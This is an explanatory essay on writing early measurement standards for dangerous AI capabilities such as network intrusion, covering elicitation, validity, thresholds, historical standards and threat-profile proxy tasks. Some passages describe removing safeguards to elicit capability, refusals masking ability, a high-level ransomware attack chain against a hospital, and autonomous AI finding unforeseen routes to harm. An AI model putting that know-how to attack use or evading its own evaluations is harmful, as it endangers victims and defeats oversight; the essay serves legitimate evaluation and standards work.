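# Writing measurement standards for AI capabilities that have not yet appeared

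## What a capability standard contains, and why writing one early is hard

A capability standard is an agreed document about measuring what an AI system can do. It may define a capability, describe a test for it, or set the level at which a developer or regulator has to act. Governments want these standards most for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. They want them before any system has the capability, so that testing can give warning before the first disaster. A standard written before the thing it covers exists is called an anticipatory standard. Writing one is hard because its writers have nothing to try the test on, a problem that writers of ordinary standards seldom face.

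### What standards bodies publish

A standards body is an organisation that agrees on and publishes common definitions, test methods or requirements. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which calls a standard "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". Companies mostly follow standards by choice. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that a voluntary standard can become binding when lawmakers refer to it in a regulation. According to the same paper, industry leads most of the work of writing standards, and committees decide by consensus.

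Such a body can issue four kinds of document. A *vocabulary* defines terms. For a car, it specifies whether kerb weight includes the fuel in the tank. A *test method* specifies how a laboratory should measure something. In a crash test, engineers seat a dummy in the car, run the car into a wall at a set speed and read the sensors. A *required performance level* sets which results are good enough, such as the largest force that the dummy's chest may take. A *process requirement* applies to the company rather than the car. For example, it may require the company to log and investigate every complaint about its brakes. The 2024 paper treats test methods and performance levels as one group. Separating them is useful for AI capabilities because a committee can agree on how to measure something long before it agrees on how much of it is too much.

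The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued AI documents of three of these kinds in 2026. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) is a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems. The draft test method that accompanies NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers automatically scored tests of language models, from choosing the objective to reporting the result. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a process document with ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, during training or testing, takes significant actions nobody told it to take. None of the three sets a level of capability at which a developer must act. Most such levels have come from AI companies' own safety policies.

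Only a few institutions do this work at the end of 2026. In the United States much of it falls to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a small office that helps industry develop voluntary standards and tests AI systems for capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST wants it to focus on "demonstrable risks", which is difficult when nobody can yet demonstrate the capability. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) earlier in the year, and was renamed after an executive order that directed the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing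 its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. NIST lists joint work by the two. Both countries also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments whose guide for outside testers is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee on AI in which national delegations vote as equals, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards to support the EU's AI Act. AI companies test their own models and let others test them too. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US centre examine their models before release.

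### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is what an AI system can do when people prompt it well and give it suitable tools and enough computing power, whether or not it tends to do it. The tendency is called propensity. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, described propensity in a submission to NIST as the likelihood that a capability appears across different scenarios or settings. A system that can write a convincing fraudulent email but refuses nearly every user who asks for one has high capability and low propensity. Propensity can change suddenly, for example when a user finds a wording that gets round the refusal, while the capability stays the same. This is the reason to write standards for dangerous abilities in terms of capability.

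Risk depends on a system's capability, but also on who can use it, what they want, what defences they meet and how bad the result would be. A model in a locked laboratory has the same capability as a copy open to a million users, but the two pose very different risks. A capability test therefore provides only part of the information needed to judge risk.

Some dangerous capabilities belong to a person and an AI system working together. For these, testers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with other available tools, such as an internet search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the US centre's draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

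### The terms, on one example

Suppose a committee wants a test of whether an AI system can carry out a network intrusion unaided. The testers build a copy of a mid-sized company's network, with thirty machines and ordinary monitoring software, and put a marked file on the innermost server. They give the system a connection from outside. It succeeds if it copies the file out within 24 hours with no human help, and it gets 50 attempts. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

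The *measurand* is the exact quantity the testers want to determine. Here it is the share of attempts that succeed on a network of this kind, in this time, with these tools and this computing budget. The definition includes these conditions because the result depends on them. Engineers likewise state the length of a steel part at 20 °C because steel expands as it warms.

Test conditions matter much more when measuring AI capabilities than when measuring physical quantities such as length. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that lengths obey known rules (two rods end to end measure the sum of their lengths), while the basis for adding up or even ranking AI attributes can be weak. Testers have to infer a capability from performance, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions, and performance can vary a great deal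 from one setting to another.

Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The International Network advises evaluators to write down an operational definition, state what it leaves out, and measure the parts of a compound skill separately. An intrusion, for example, has at least three parts: getting in, moving from machine to machine, and staying unnoticed. A system that cannot get in scores zero on the whole task, even if it is excellent at the other parts.

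*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The same score can support one conclusion well and another poorly, so *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) starts from the claim. Evaluators first decide whether the claim is about a criterion, roughly an outcome they can observe directly, or a construct, an abstract quality they have to infer. Forty successes in 50 attempts support the claim that the system can rob the copied network. They lend less support to the claim that it could rob a hospital, whose network nobody copied, and even less to the claim that it has the all-round skill of a good human hacker.

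Convenience can also damage validity. The International Network warns that automatic scoring creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a program can instantly check whether the marked file has left the network. It is harder to score whether a competent security team would have noticed the intruder on the second day, and a committee in a hurry will be tempted to drop that question.

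A *capability threshold* is a stated level of capability at which some action is required. The committee might write that a developer whose system succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts must strengthen its security before release. The number 10 is a judgment based on how much damage people will tolerate and what the extra security costs, so two members who agree on every test result can still disagree about it.

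*Elicitation* covers the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. A model given the intrusion task in a plain chat window may succeed once in 50 attempts. With a command line, a network scanner, a file for its notes and ten times the computing budget, the same model may succeed 22 times and cross the committee's threshold. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is, since one that refuses to attack the network scores zero, as does one that cannot do it. Partly for this reason, developers frequently give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Elicitation may instead overstate capability, because testers who adjust their prompts to one network until the system gets through may have given it part of the solution.

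This conflicts with the usual idea of a standard test, in which every laboratory follows the same steps. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, and a low score then reflects the prompt rather than the model's capability. The International Network resolves the conflict by using the same scoring rules for all models but letting prompts and settings differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

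A *positive control* is a case that testers already know has the property, which they run to show that the test can detect it. In the intrusion test, a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their networks, could take the AI system's place. If the penetration tester also fails, perhaps because the file server was switched off, an AI system's score of zero is not evidence that it lacks the ability. If the penetration tester succeeds, the task is possible and the scoring works, but the test might still miss an equally able AI system, which may need tools or instructions that a person does not.

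### The missing specimens

Designers normally calibrate a test on specimens known to have the property and specimens known to lack it. For example, a laboratory with a new blood test for a disease tries it on samples from known patients and from healthy people. The share of patients who test positive is the test's sensitivity, and the share of healthy people who test negative is its specificity. The counts also show how confident the laboratory can be in these figures. If all 60 of 60 patients test positive, the laboratory can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the test's sensitivity is at least 95 per cent, because a test with a lower sensitivity would detect all 60 less than one time in twenty.

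If the intrusion committee had been working in 2020, when no language model could do anything of the kind, the first group would have been empty. Sensitivity would have been zero out of zero, so every value between 0 and 100 per cent would have fit the evidence equally well. Car safety testing, which ABC News contrasted with AI testing, did not have this problem. Federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside to measure what a collision does to a human body, and real collisions had injured many people before anyone built a dummy.

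The committee can still measure specificity by running the test on existing systems, but the result is of little use. These systems all score 0 out of 50, so any threshold from 1 to 50 classifies them correctly, as does a broken test that always returns zero. The committee therefore can't use these scores to choose a threshold or to tell whether the test works.

The second group is also less certain than the healthy blood donors, because doctors have other ways of finding out who is ill. The committee's main reason for believing that a given system cannot break into networks is that it failed when somebody asked it to. Apollo Research pointed out in its submission that when a test finds nothing, it is hard to know whether the model lacks the property or the experiment had a flaw. Some systems in the second group may therefore have the capability and be there only because of poor elicitation.

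Two errors can follow, and the committee cannot estimate how likely either is. One is a test that misses the capability when it appears. For example, the members might picture an intruder that exploits flaws in software, so they build a test network full of software. Some years later, a developer produces a system that is mediocre at exploiting those flaws but very good at phoning the help desk in an employee's voice to ask for a new password. Because the test network has no help desk, the system scores close to zero, and the developer releases it with only the safeguards a harmless product would need.

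The other error is a false alarm. The committee builds its network out of well-known flaws, because those are the ones it can document. A later system trained on published instructions for exploiting them all succeeds 45 times in 50, although real companies fixed those flaws long ago. The International Network calls this contamination, meaning that a system whose training data included the contents of a test may score higher than it would on unfamiliar material. The developer holds back a useful product unnecessarily, and people take the next alarm less seriously.

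Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. A laboratory with samples from real patients can calculate how many more healthy people would be sent for a needless scan for each additional patient caught, and choose a threshold on that basis. The 2020 committee could have counted false alarms among the systems of its day, and would have found none at any threshold. To estimate misses, it would have had only its members' guesses about what the first capable system would look like.

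## Deciding when to write, and what kind of document

The 2020 committee could have avoided guessing by waiting for a system to break into its test network, but waiting uses up warning time because committees work slowly. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. As an invented example, suppose the committee starts work when a system first succeeds in 1 of its 50 attempts, and the best score then doubles every six months. The best system would succeed in 8 of 50 attempts by the time the committee published an 18-month standard, and in all 50 by the time it published a 36-month one.

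### Before, during and after

Researchers who study standardisation sort standards by when committees write them. The telecommunications engineer Mostafa Sherif devised one such scheme and later worked on it with Tineke Egyedi. Ho and O'Sullivan's *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* summarises it. Sherif starts from the S-curve, the common pattern in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all.

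Committees write *anticipatory* standards, such as Bluetooth, around the time a technology is introduced. These standards define the concepts and components engineers need for their first trials and let products from different makers work together from the start. Because nobody yet knows what users want, the committee may fill the document with details that turn out not to matter. Sherif and Egyedi therefore advise a narrow scope and a minimum set of features.

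*Participatory* standards, such as the V.90 standard for 56-kilobit modems, develop in step with the products. Engineers try something, find out what is wrong with it, and correct the standard.

*Responsive* standards are written after a product has sold with some success. They record what works and spread it to companies that have not learned it yet. But if a committee waits too long, incompatible versions become established and their owners will not give them up, as happened with television transmission.

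Many standards mix these types. The GSM standard for mobile phones provided a platform for future growth, and its writers also adjusted it as the market responded. A standard for a dangerous AI capability would also have to mix them. AI systems are already in wide use, so testers can refine their methods for running and scoring tests on existing models, and only the part about the dangerous level has to be anticipatory.

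David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's early architects, argued that standards should be written between two peaks of activity around a new subject, which he called elephants. An extract from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks*, posted online as *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014), describes his theory. The first peak is a burst of research, and the second is the wave of investment that follows when companies discover the subject. If a committee writes before the research is finished, it may misunderstand the subject and produce a bad standard. If it writes after the investment, companies have already committed themselves to different methods and ignore the standard. When the peaks are close together, the committee has too little time between them to do its work.

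In AI, Clark's two humps of research and investment overlap, because companies are investing billions while basic questions about measurement remain open. His theory implies that there is no good time to write a complete standard for such a field. It still allows for writing different parts at different times, because research on some parts finishes sooner than on others.

### Two early standards that failed

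Tanenbaum's example of a standard that got crushed was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an attempt to give every make of computer a common way to exchange data. In the 1970s IBM, Digital and Honeywell had incompatible network designs. In 1977 ISO set up a committee, whose history Andrew Russell tells in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). Dozens of delegates from ten countries held their first full meeting in February and March 1978. They divided networking into seven layers, from the cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, and planned to write protocols (rules for exchanging data) for each layer. ISO published the layer model as an international standard in 1984. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

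By then a rival set of protocols, TCP/IP, was already in use. The ARPANET, the US military's research network, had required its users to adopt TCP/IP since 1 January 1983, and the protocols still carry internet traffic. Maathuis and Smit, in *The Battle Between Standards* (2003), stress that the TCP/IP standard was a by-product of a working system, while the OSI committee wrote its framework first and expected systems to follow.

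OSI was in some ways the better product on paper. Maathuis and Smit quote the networking author William Stallings, who wrote in May 1988 that TCP/IP's programs for file transfer and email were years behind their OSI equivalents. But users could not get OSI software for much of what they needed. Daniel Karrenberg, who helped run a European network for Unix users, called TCP/IP the only usable open protocols at the time.

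Russell blames the committee's openness for the delay. Anyone with an interest could take part, including companies that had reason to slow the work down. Computer engineers wanted to route each packet of data separately through the network, while telephone engineers wanted a connection set up in advance. The committee included both options, which made the standard larger and more complicated. Delegates also argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". Manufacturers then had to buy the finished standards from ISO on paper, while TCP/IP was free. In 1989 the OSI supporter Brian Carpenter gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. The project had nearly stalled by the early 1990s and ended in the middle of the decade.

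The OSI committee started before anyone had built a system of the kind it described, and finished after a competitor had won the users. Starting early doesn't help if the committee takes ten years. IEEE Spectrum credits the project with training a generation of network engineers, which is a real benefit but a poor reason to write a standard.

ISO's information resource dictionary standard had a quieter end. Such a dictionary is a central catalogue of an organisation's data that records what each item means, where it is stored and which programs use it. In the late 1980s, computing was changing faster than formal standards bodies could follow. *The diffusion of anticipatory standards* (Byrne and Golder, 2002) describes how these bodies began writing standards ahead of the technology, hoping to guide the market before it settled on something worse. The dictionary standard was one of these.

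*A longitudinal study of the diffusion of the ISO/IEC information resource dictionary* (Byrne, 2001) followed the standard's adoption over eleven years and found two weaknesses. The standard had no installed base of users to attract others, and the consensus process was slow. Meanwhile, programmers moved to object-oriented methods, which keep data together with the code that acts on them, and companies bought middleware, software that passes data between programs. Once programs could exchange data directly, fewer people needed a central catalogue.

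Both committees were designing something for other people to build, and the design was of little use until many companies adopted it. A capability test, by contrast, can give a warning even if only one developer runs it. But it shares the dictionary's risk of describing a future that does not arrive. The intrusion committee's network without a help desk is the same kind of mistake.

### Two early standards that worked

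For 5G mobile networks, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, instead specified what the design had to achieve and left the design itself to others. Its working group completed the draft requirements in February 2017 (ITU, 2017), and the final version, *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)*, followed in November. (IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G.) The industry partnership 3GPP finished its first 5G radio specification in December 2017 and a fuller one in June 2018.

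The requirements include a peak download speed of 20 gigabits per second, a delay of at most 1 millisecond for the most urgent traffic, and capacity for a million devices per square kilometre. Companion documents explain how to submit and evaluate a design. Evaluators could assess a design without a working network, using calculation, simulation, or inspection, which means reading the design to see whether it contains a feature.

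Peak speed is an example of a requirement checked by calculation. It equals the bandwidth, or the amount of radio spectrum in use, multiplied by the number of bits per second the design can carry in each hertz. The ITU asked for at least 30 bits per second per hertz on downloads. A design that just meets this figure needs about 670 megahertz of bandwidth (20 billion divided by 30) to reach 20 gigabits per second. In guidance from the same year, the ITU anticipated bandwidths from several hundred megahertz up to at least 1 gigahertz, so the target was achievable. Independent groups then checked the candidate designs. In December 2019 the 5G Infrastructure Association (2019), a European industry body, submitted a preliminary evaluation that used all three methods.

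This worked for 5G because engineers had already measured speed, delay and bandwidth on earlier mobile networks, and they understood radio waves well enough to trust a simulation. Ho and O'Sullivan call this kind of document a performance standard, because it fixes the result and leaves engineers free to choose the design. OSI and the dictionary standard were closer to the opposite type, which prescribes the solution.

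The ITU is now repeating the procedure for 6G. In a June 2025 contribution, 6G-IA (2025), another European industry body, listed interoperability among the capabilities to evaluate but marked target values as "not applicable", with the details still under discussion. A committee can therefore list a capability as important without making up a target value for it.

UN Regulation 157 set tests for automated lane keeping before any approved system was on the road. In automated lane keeping, a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver does something else. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the regulation in June 2020, and it came into force in January 2021. Japan approved the first such car, a Honda, in November 2020, and Germany approved a Mercedes system under the regulation in December 2021.

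The first version had a narrow scope. It allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, except in an emergency.

One of the tests deals with a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. No system can avoid every such collision, so the regulation needed a line between avoidable and unavoidable ones. Its writers worked one out from braking. Call the difference in speed between the two cars *v*, in metres per second. Allow 0.35 seconds before the brakes act, during which the gap shrinks by 0.35*v* metres. Then assume braking at 6 metres per second squared, which uses up another *v*²/12 metres before the speeds match. Dividing the total by *v* gives the time to collision at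 which braking is just enough:

time to collision = *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds

If the automated car is 36 km/h faster than the other car, *v* is 10 and the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The automated car must avoid the crash if it has more time than that and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The writers could derive this formula from what they knew about how cars brake, without needing an automated car. They could also compare the system with a human driver. The regulation's guidance models a competent one, who takes about three-quarters of a second to start braking after noticing a danger. In June 2022, once carmakers had some experience with the narrow version, the forum extended the regulation to speeds of up to 130 km/h.

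AI testers have nothing as dependable as the braking formula. No known law converts a system's score on a copied network into its chance of breaking into a real hospital's network. But testers can compare systems with skilled people, and they can start with a narrow scope. The two successes therefore support writing standards early for quantities that people already know how to measure, but give much less support for setting an early pass mark on a test whose validity is unknown.

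### Whether to write early at all

The computer scientist John Sowa argued in *The Law of Standards* that most successful standards tidy up something that already works. He wrote that attempts to design a new system from scratch and declare it standard before anyone has used it mostly fail, and that even the best new designs go through several rounds before they settle. His argument fits OSI and the dictionary standard well, but it fits the 5G requirements badly because the ITU was not designing the system.

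Sowa's argument is about wasted effort, such as the great deal that went into OSI. Lock-in is a different danger. Once companies have built equipment, trained staff and signed contracts around a standard, they are reluctant to switch to a better one. Similarly, AI developers might spend years tuning their procedures and collecting results on the intrusion committee's thirty-machine network, then resist a new network because their old results would be useless for comparison.

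False assurance is the most serious danger for a safety test. Roberts and Ziosi note that European standards written by CEN and CENELEC will create a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, so a company can show that it complies with the law by following the standard. If such a standard specified the test network without a help desk, a developer who relied on it and wrongly released a system would also have a document showing that it had met its legal duty. Without the standard, a regulator might have asked how the developer had tested the system.

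The argument for writing early is that developers will test without a standard, each choosing its own tasks, tools and pass mark. Because scores depend heavily on elicitation, a government cannot compare the results, even if every company reports them honestly. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees already complained of too many overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and government institutes. This lets companies pick whichever rulebook suits them, a practice called forum shopping. A late standard also has to displace all these private tests, and OSI was in a similar position. NIST acted early in cryptography by standardising defences against quantum computers that nobody had yet built.

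Lock-in may be the weaker half of the objection. *The Role of Standardisation in Support of Emerging Technologies in the UK* (Brown, Knee and Blind, 2022), a study for the British government, reviewed the research on standards and innovation and concluded that the benefits outweigh the risk of lock-in, at least when the process is open and the standard contains no inaccessible intellectual property. The people consulted for the study saw no single best time to write a standard, because technologies differ too much. But the study was about innovation and commerce, where a bad standard costs money, so it does little to answer the concern about false assurance.

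A committee can limit both dangers by how it structures the document. *The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (Gaynor and Bradner, 2001) recommends writing standards in modules and in stages when the market is uncertain, so that engineers can replace one part without disturbing the rest. In a capability standard, the definition, the scoring rules, the set of tasks and the threshold can each be a separate part. If attackers start phoning help desks, the committee can add a help desk to the network without changing the definition of intrusion. To guard against false assurance, an early document should also state which conclusions a low score does not support, and no law should treat a low score on it as proof of safety.

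### What formal bodies should write

Roberts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Ziosi, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, want formal standards bodies to avoid the newest questions. They interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in language models. The experts respected bodies such as ISO for their procedures and reputation, but doubted that these bodies could keep up with the technology or settle questions of value by technical consensus. Efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened points that others had nearly agreed on.

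Roberts and Ziosi conclude from this that formal bodies should write higher-level standards on "trailing-edge" problems, which are already well established, and concentrate on processes and management. They would leave the detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" problems to more agile organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry group MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks. For example, the formal standard might require a company to evaluate its model, and the specification would identify which benchmark to run.

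The two successes do not fit this division neatly. Roberts and Ziosi count the ITU among the world's three principal standards bodies, and it set precise figures for a technology that was still unfinished. The UN vehicle forum, an intergovernmental body with procedures at least as formal, wrote a formula into a regulation. Both bodies set detailed requirements for leading-edge technology.

But both also shared the work with others. The ITU wrote the requirements and the evaluation method, 3GPP designed the radio, and outside groups did the evaluating. The vehicle forum left the sensors and software to the carmakers. The formal bodies kept the parts that relied on settled measurement methods, which happened to include exact numbers. They also had time, because mobile generations arrive roughly ten years apart. A requirement that takes three years to write is still useful when the equipment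 arrives, whereas an AI benchmark may be saturated by then.

It therefore seems better to go by how settled the measurement is than by how detailed the document is. For AI capabilities, formal bodies can already agree on definitions, on what a laboratory must report about its tools and computing budget, and on how to count a success. Task sets and elicitation methods change too quickly for this, and Roberts and Ziosi are right to leave them to the institutes. Setting the threshold also involves a judgment about acceptable harm, so the doubts Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had about value-laden questions apply directly, although the interviews were about fairness, not dangerous capabilities. The vehicle forum could make such a judgment because its voting members are governments.

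Roberts and Ziosi found that the links between standards bodies and the safety institutes appeared weak. If those links stay weak, a formal standard could require a test that no institute maintains.

### Matching the document to the evidence

Standards bodies publish some kinds of document for subjects where knowledge is still incomplete. Ho and O'Sullivan explain that ISO reserves full international standards for mature subjects with wide agreement. A technical specification or a publicly available specification suits a subject that is still developing or on which members have not yet agreed. A technical report informs readers and sets no requirements. Britain's national standards body, BSI, offers two faster routes of its own, called PAS and Flex, and Brown and colleagues found that many emerging fields had used them to begin standardization.

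The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has used several of these forms to address bias. It published a technical report on bias in 2021, a vocabulary covering bias and fairness in 2022, and a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in 2024. Nanotechnology committees started with terminology.

For a dangerous capability, the choice depends on what testers have been able to check. A committee that is further along with some parts of its subject than others can issue several documents at once. The table assumes that each document builds on the ones above it.

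| What people know | Document that suits it | Sign that it came too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that a capability would be dangerous but describe it in different ways. No accepted test exists. | Vocabulary | Two testers read the same definition and disagree about whether a given result counts as the capability. |
| Several tests exist. Their results conflict, or nobody has compared them. | Technical report that compares the methods and sets no pass mark | Regulators or customers treat one of the methods as a requirement, or testers abandon most of them within a year. |
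| Different laboratories get similar results with one method, and it detects skilled people or easier versions of the capability. No AI system has the full capability yet. | Provisional specification with an expiry date and any threshold marked as provisional | Laboratories have to depart from the text to get a system's best performance, or a system shows the capability in real use after a low score. |
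| Testers have tried the method on systems that have the capability and systems that lack it, and know how often it errs in each direction. | Full standard | Developers follow the standard for legal reasons but rely on a different test for their own decisions. |

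## Turning a feared harm into something measurable

People usually bring a standards committee a fear, for example that AI will help criminals shut down hospitals. No laboratory can test for that directly, so the committee has to work backwards from the harm to an ability that would make it possible, then to a task that testers can safely use to measure that ability.

### From the harm to the test

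The work begins with a description of how the harm would come about. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends writing a threat profile. The profile names the attackers, the chain of tasks they must complete, the tasks a model could help with, and the harm that follows. Suppose the committee fears that criminals will lock a hospital's records and demand money to unlock them, so that the hospital has to turn patients away. The attackers in its profile are a small group who can buy ready-made tools but have no expert among them. (This example and its numbers are invented.)

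Next, the committee lists the steps in the attack. It can start from existing lists, such as the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which divides an attack into seven stages, or MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods used in real attacks. Five steps are enough for the hospital example. The group has to study its target, get into the network, reach the records unnoticed, lock them, and collect the money.

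The committee then asks which of these steps stop the group today. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a step a bottleneck in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. To find the bottlenecks, they used detailed records of real breaches and asked experts how much each phase of some past attacks had cost relative to the others. They argue that AI's main danger in this field is that it could make the expensive phases cheap.

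A calculation from the NIST draft shows why bottlenecks matter. If a model automates a task that takes 20 per cent of an operation's time, attackers can in theory carry out 25 per cent more attacks, because 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. Suppose the criminal group needs ten weeks for each attack, including half a week to study the hospital and six weeks to find its way to the records. Automating the study allows about 5 per cent more attacks, while automating the search for the records allows two and a half times as many as before. NIST warns that real effects will be less regular, since the additional targets may be harder to attack, or cheaper attacks may attract new criminals. Besides saving time, a model can make each attack more likely to succeed, or let people carry out attacks they previously could not.

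For each bottleneck, the committee names the ability that would remove it and chooses a proxy task, a safe or cheap task that testers use instead of the dangerous one.

| Step | What stops the group now | Ability that would remove the obstacle | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the hospital | Very little | None needed | None |
| Get into the network | The hospital's defences hold against the tools the group can buy | Finding a way in, through software or through staff, that those tools miss | Gain access to a copied network with simulated staff |
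| Reach the records unnoticed | The work takes an expert, or many weeks | Finding and reaching a particular machine in an unfamiliar, monitored network without alerting a competent security team | Start from a machine inside the copy and reach a marked file while monitoring runs |
| Lock the records | Very little, since the group buys the software | None needed | None |
| Collect the money | Very little, since other criminals sell this service | None needed | None |

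In the third row, the testers start the system inside the network so they can measure this part of the intrusion separately from getting in.

Proxy tasks differ in how closely they resemble the misuse they stand in for. NIST distinguishes tasks that closely match the misuse, safe versions that need the same abilities, single steps of the misuse, tasks that need similar skills, and tasks that are merely easier. Testers can build unusually close proxies in computer security because they can copy a network or get an owner's permission to attack a real one.

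Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges as proxies. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, but newer models have made that score irrelevant. The study is still useful because it showed that the tests of the time concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often overlooked evading detection and keeping access. A committee that starts from the harm, rather than from the available tests, has a chance of noticing such gaps instead of repeating them.

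The chain can also be written as an argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, starts with the claim that a model lacks capabilities that pose unacceptable cyber risks. It divides this into narrower claims about risk models, proxy tasks, test settings and results, each with its own evidence, so that a critic can point to the exact claim they doubt.

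### What the chain assumes

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind arguments of this kind. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

One assumption is that the committee has found every route to the harm. A single real attack by an unlisted route would disprove this. The committee can look for gaps earlier by asking two teams to list routes separately. Suppose one team lists 20 routes and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's routes. If it has also found two-thirds of all routes, there are 30 in total, five more than the 25 the teams found between them. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging some fish and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Teams with similar training tend to overlook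 the same routes, so the real number missing is probably higher than five.

The gaps are probably larger in practice, because most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identifies two kinds of route to harm missing from the first version of Anthropic's safety policy. Attackers might combine several models that each look safe alone, and AI might contribute to a disaster indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race. Barnett and Thiergart think a complete list may be achievable for misuse, because evaluators only have to find the routes that human attackers would find. They are much less hopeful about AI systems that act on their own, which may notice routes no human would.

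The chain also assumes that a system that fails the proxy task lacks the real ability. This is true only if anything that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. A person who can do the dangerous task but fails the proxy would be a counterexample, and the committee can look for such people before any AI system has the ability. It could give the proxy to twenty professional penetration testers who regularly reach protected files in clients' networks, as positive controls. If six of them fail, the proxy requires something that the real job does not. Even if all twenty pass, an AI system might do the job in a way that no human would, and still fail the proxy.

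A system may also fail because of poor elicitation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta, which tested how readily its Llama 3 model complied with requests for harmful content. Anyone can cheaply retrain that model to remove its safeguards, so its refusals were poor evidence about the risk.

When the aim is to get warning of future models, the chain also needs an assumption about precursor capabilities, which are abilities that the dangerous capability requires and that testers expect to appear before it. Developers test for them so that they can stop in time. The assumption would be false if a system had the dangerous ability without the precursor. It would also be false if one test found neither ability and the next found both, because the warning would come too late. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are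 likely, such as simple programming before writing complicated code with a hidden back door. But they know of no rigorous way to establish the order in advance, and they point out that both abilities may come from the same underlying improvement.

The Gemini results show that intuition about the order in which abilities appear can easily be wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 40 per cent of the tasks about avoiding detection and identification, but on only about 6 per cent of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. People might expect a model to learn to break in before it learns to hide, but a committee that used breaking in as its precursor for hiding would have been monitoring the wrong ability.

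Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate. They acknowledge that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions, so enforcing the rule strictly would stop a great deal of work. Without settling whether regulators should adopt this rule, a standards committee can print each assumption next to the test, along with the observation that would refute it, and withdraw the test if someone makes that observation.

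### The system, the person or the world

The committee still has to choose what to measure, called the measurand. Perrier argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose. For the hospital, the committee could measure what the system does alone, how much it helps a person, or what happens in the world.

Measuring the system alone is the easiest option. A program can run and score hundreds of attempts, and another laboratory can repeat them. The committee can also define this measurand completely before any system has the ability, as in the earlier intrusion test. But this measurement leaves out the user. A model that gets lost in the network after an hour would score zero, even if it could give the criminals good advice at the two points where they usually get stuck.

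Uplift measures how much a model helps people with a task. NIST notes that many tasks do not divide neatly into a human part and a machine part, so only testing people and AI together gives a directly meaningful result. These tests take a lot of labour. Suppose 20 per cent of novices succeed without the model, and the committee wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent. At the usual level of statistical significance, it needs about 80 people in each group. If each person works for a week, the study takes three years of human labour for one version of one model. The same arithmetic applies to trials of novices doing laboratory biology.

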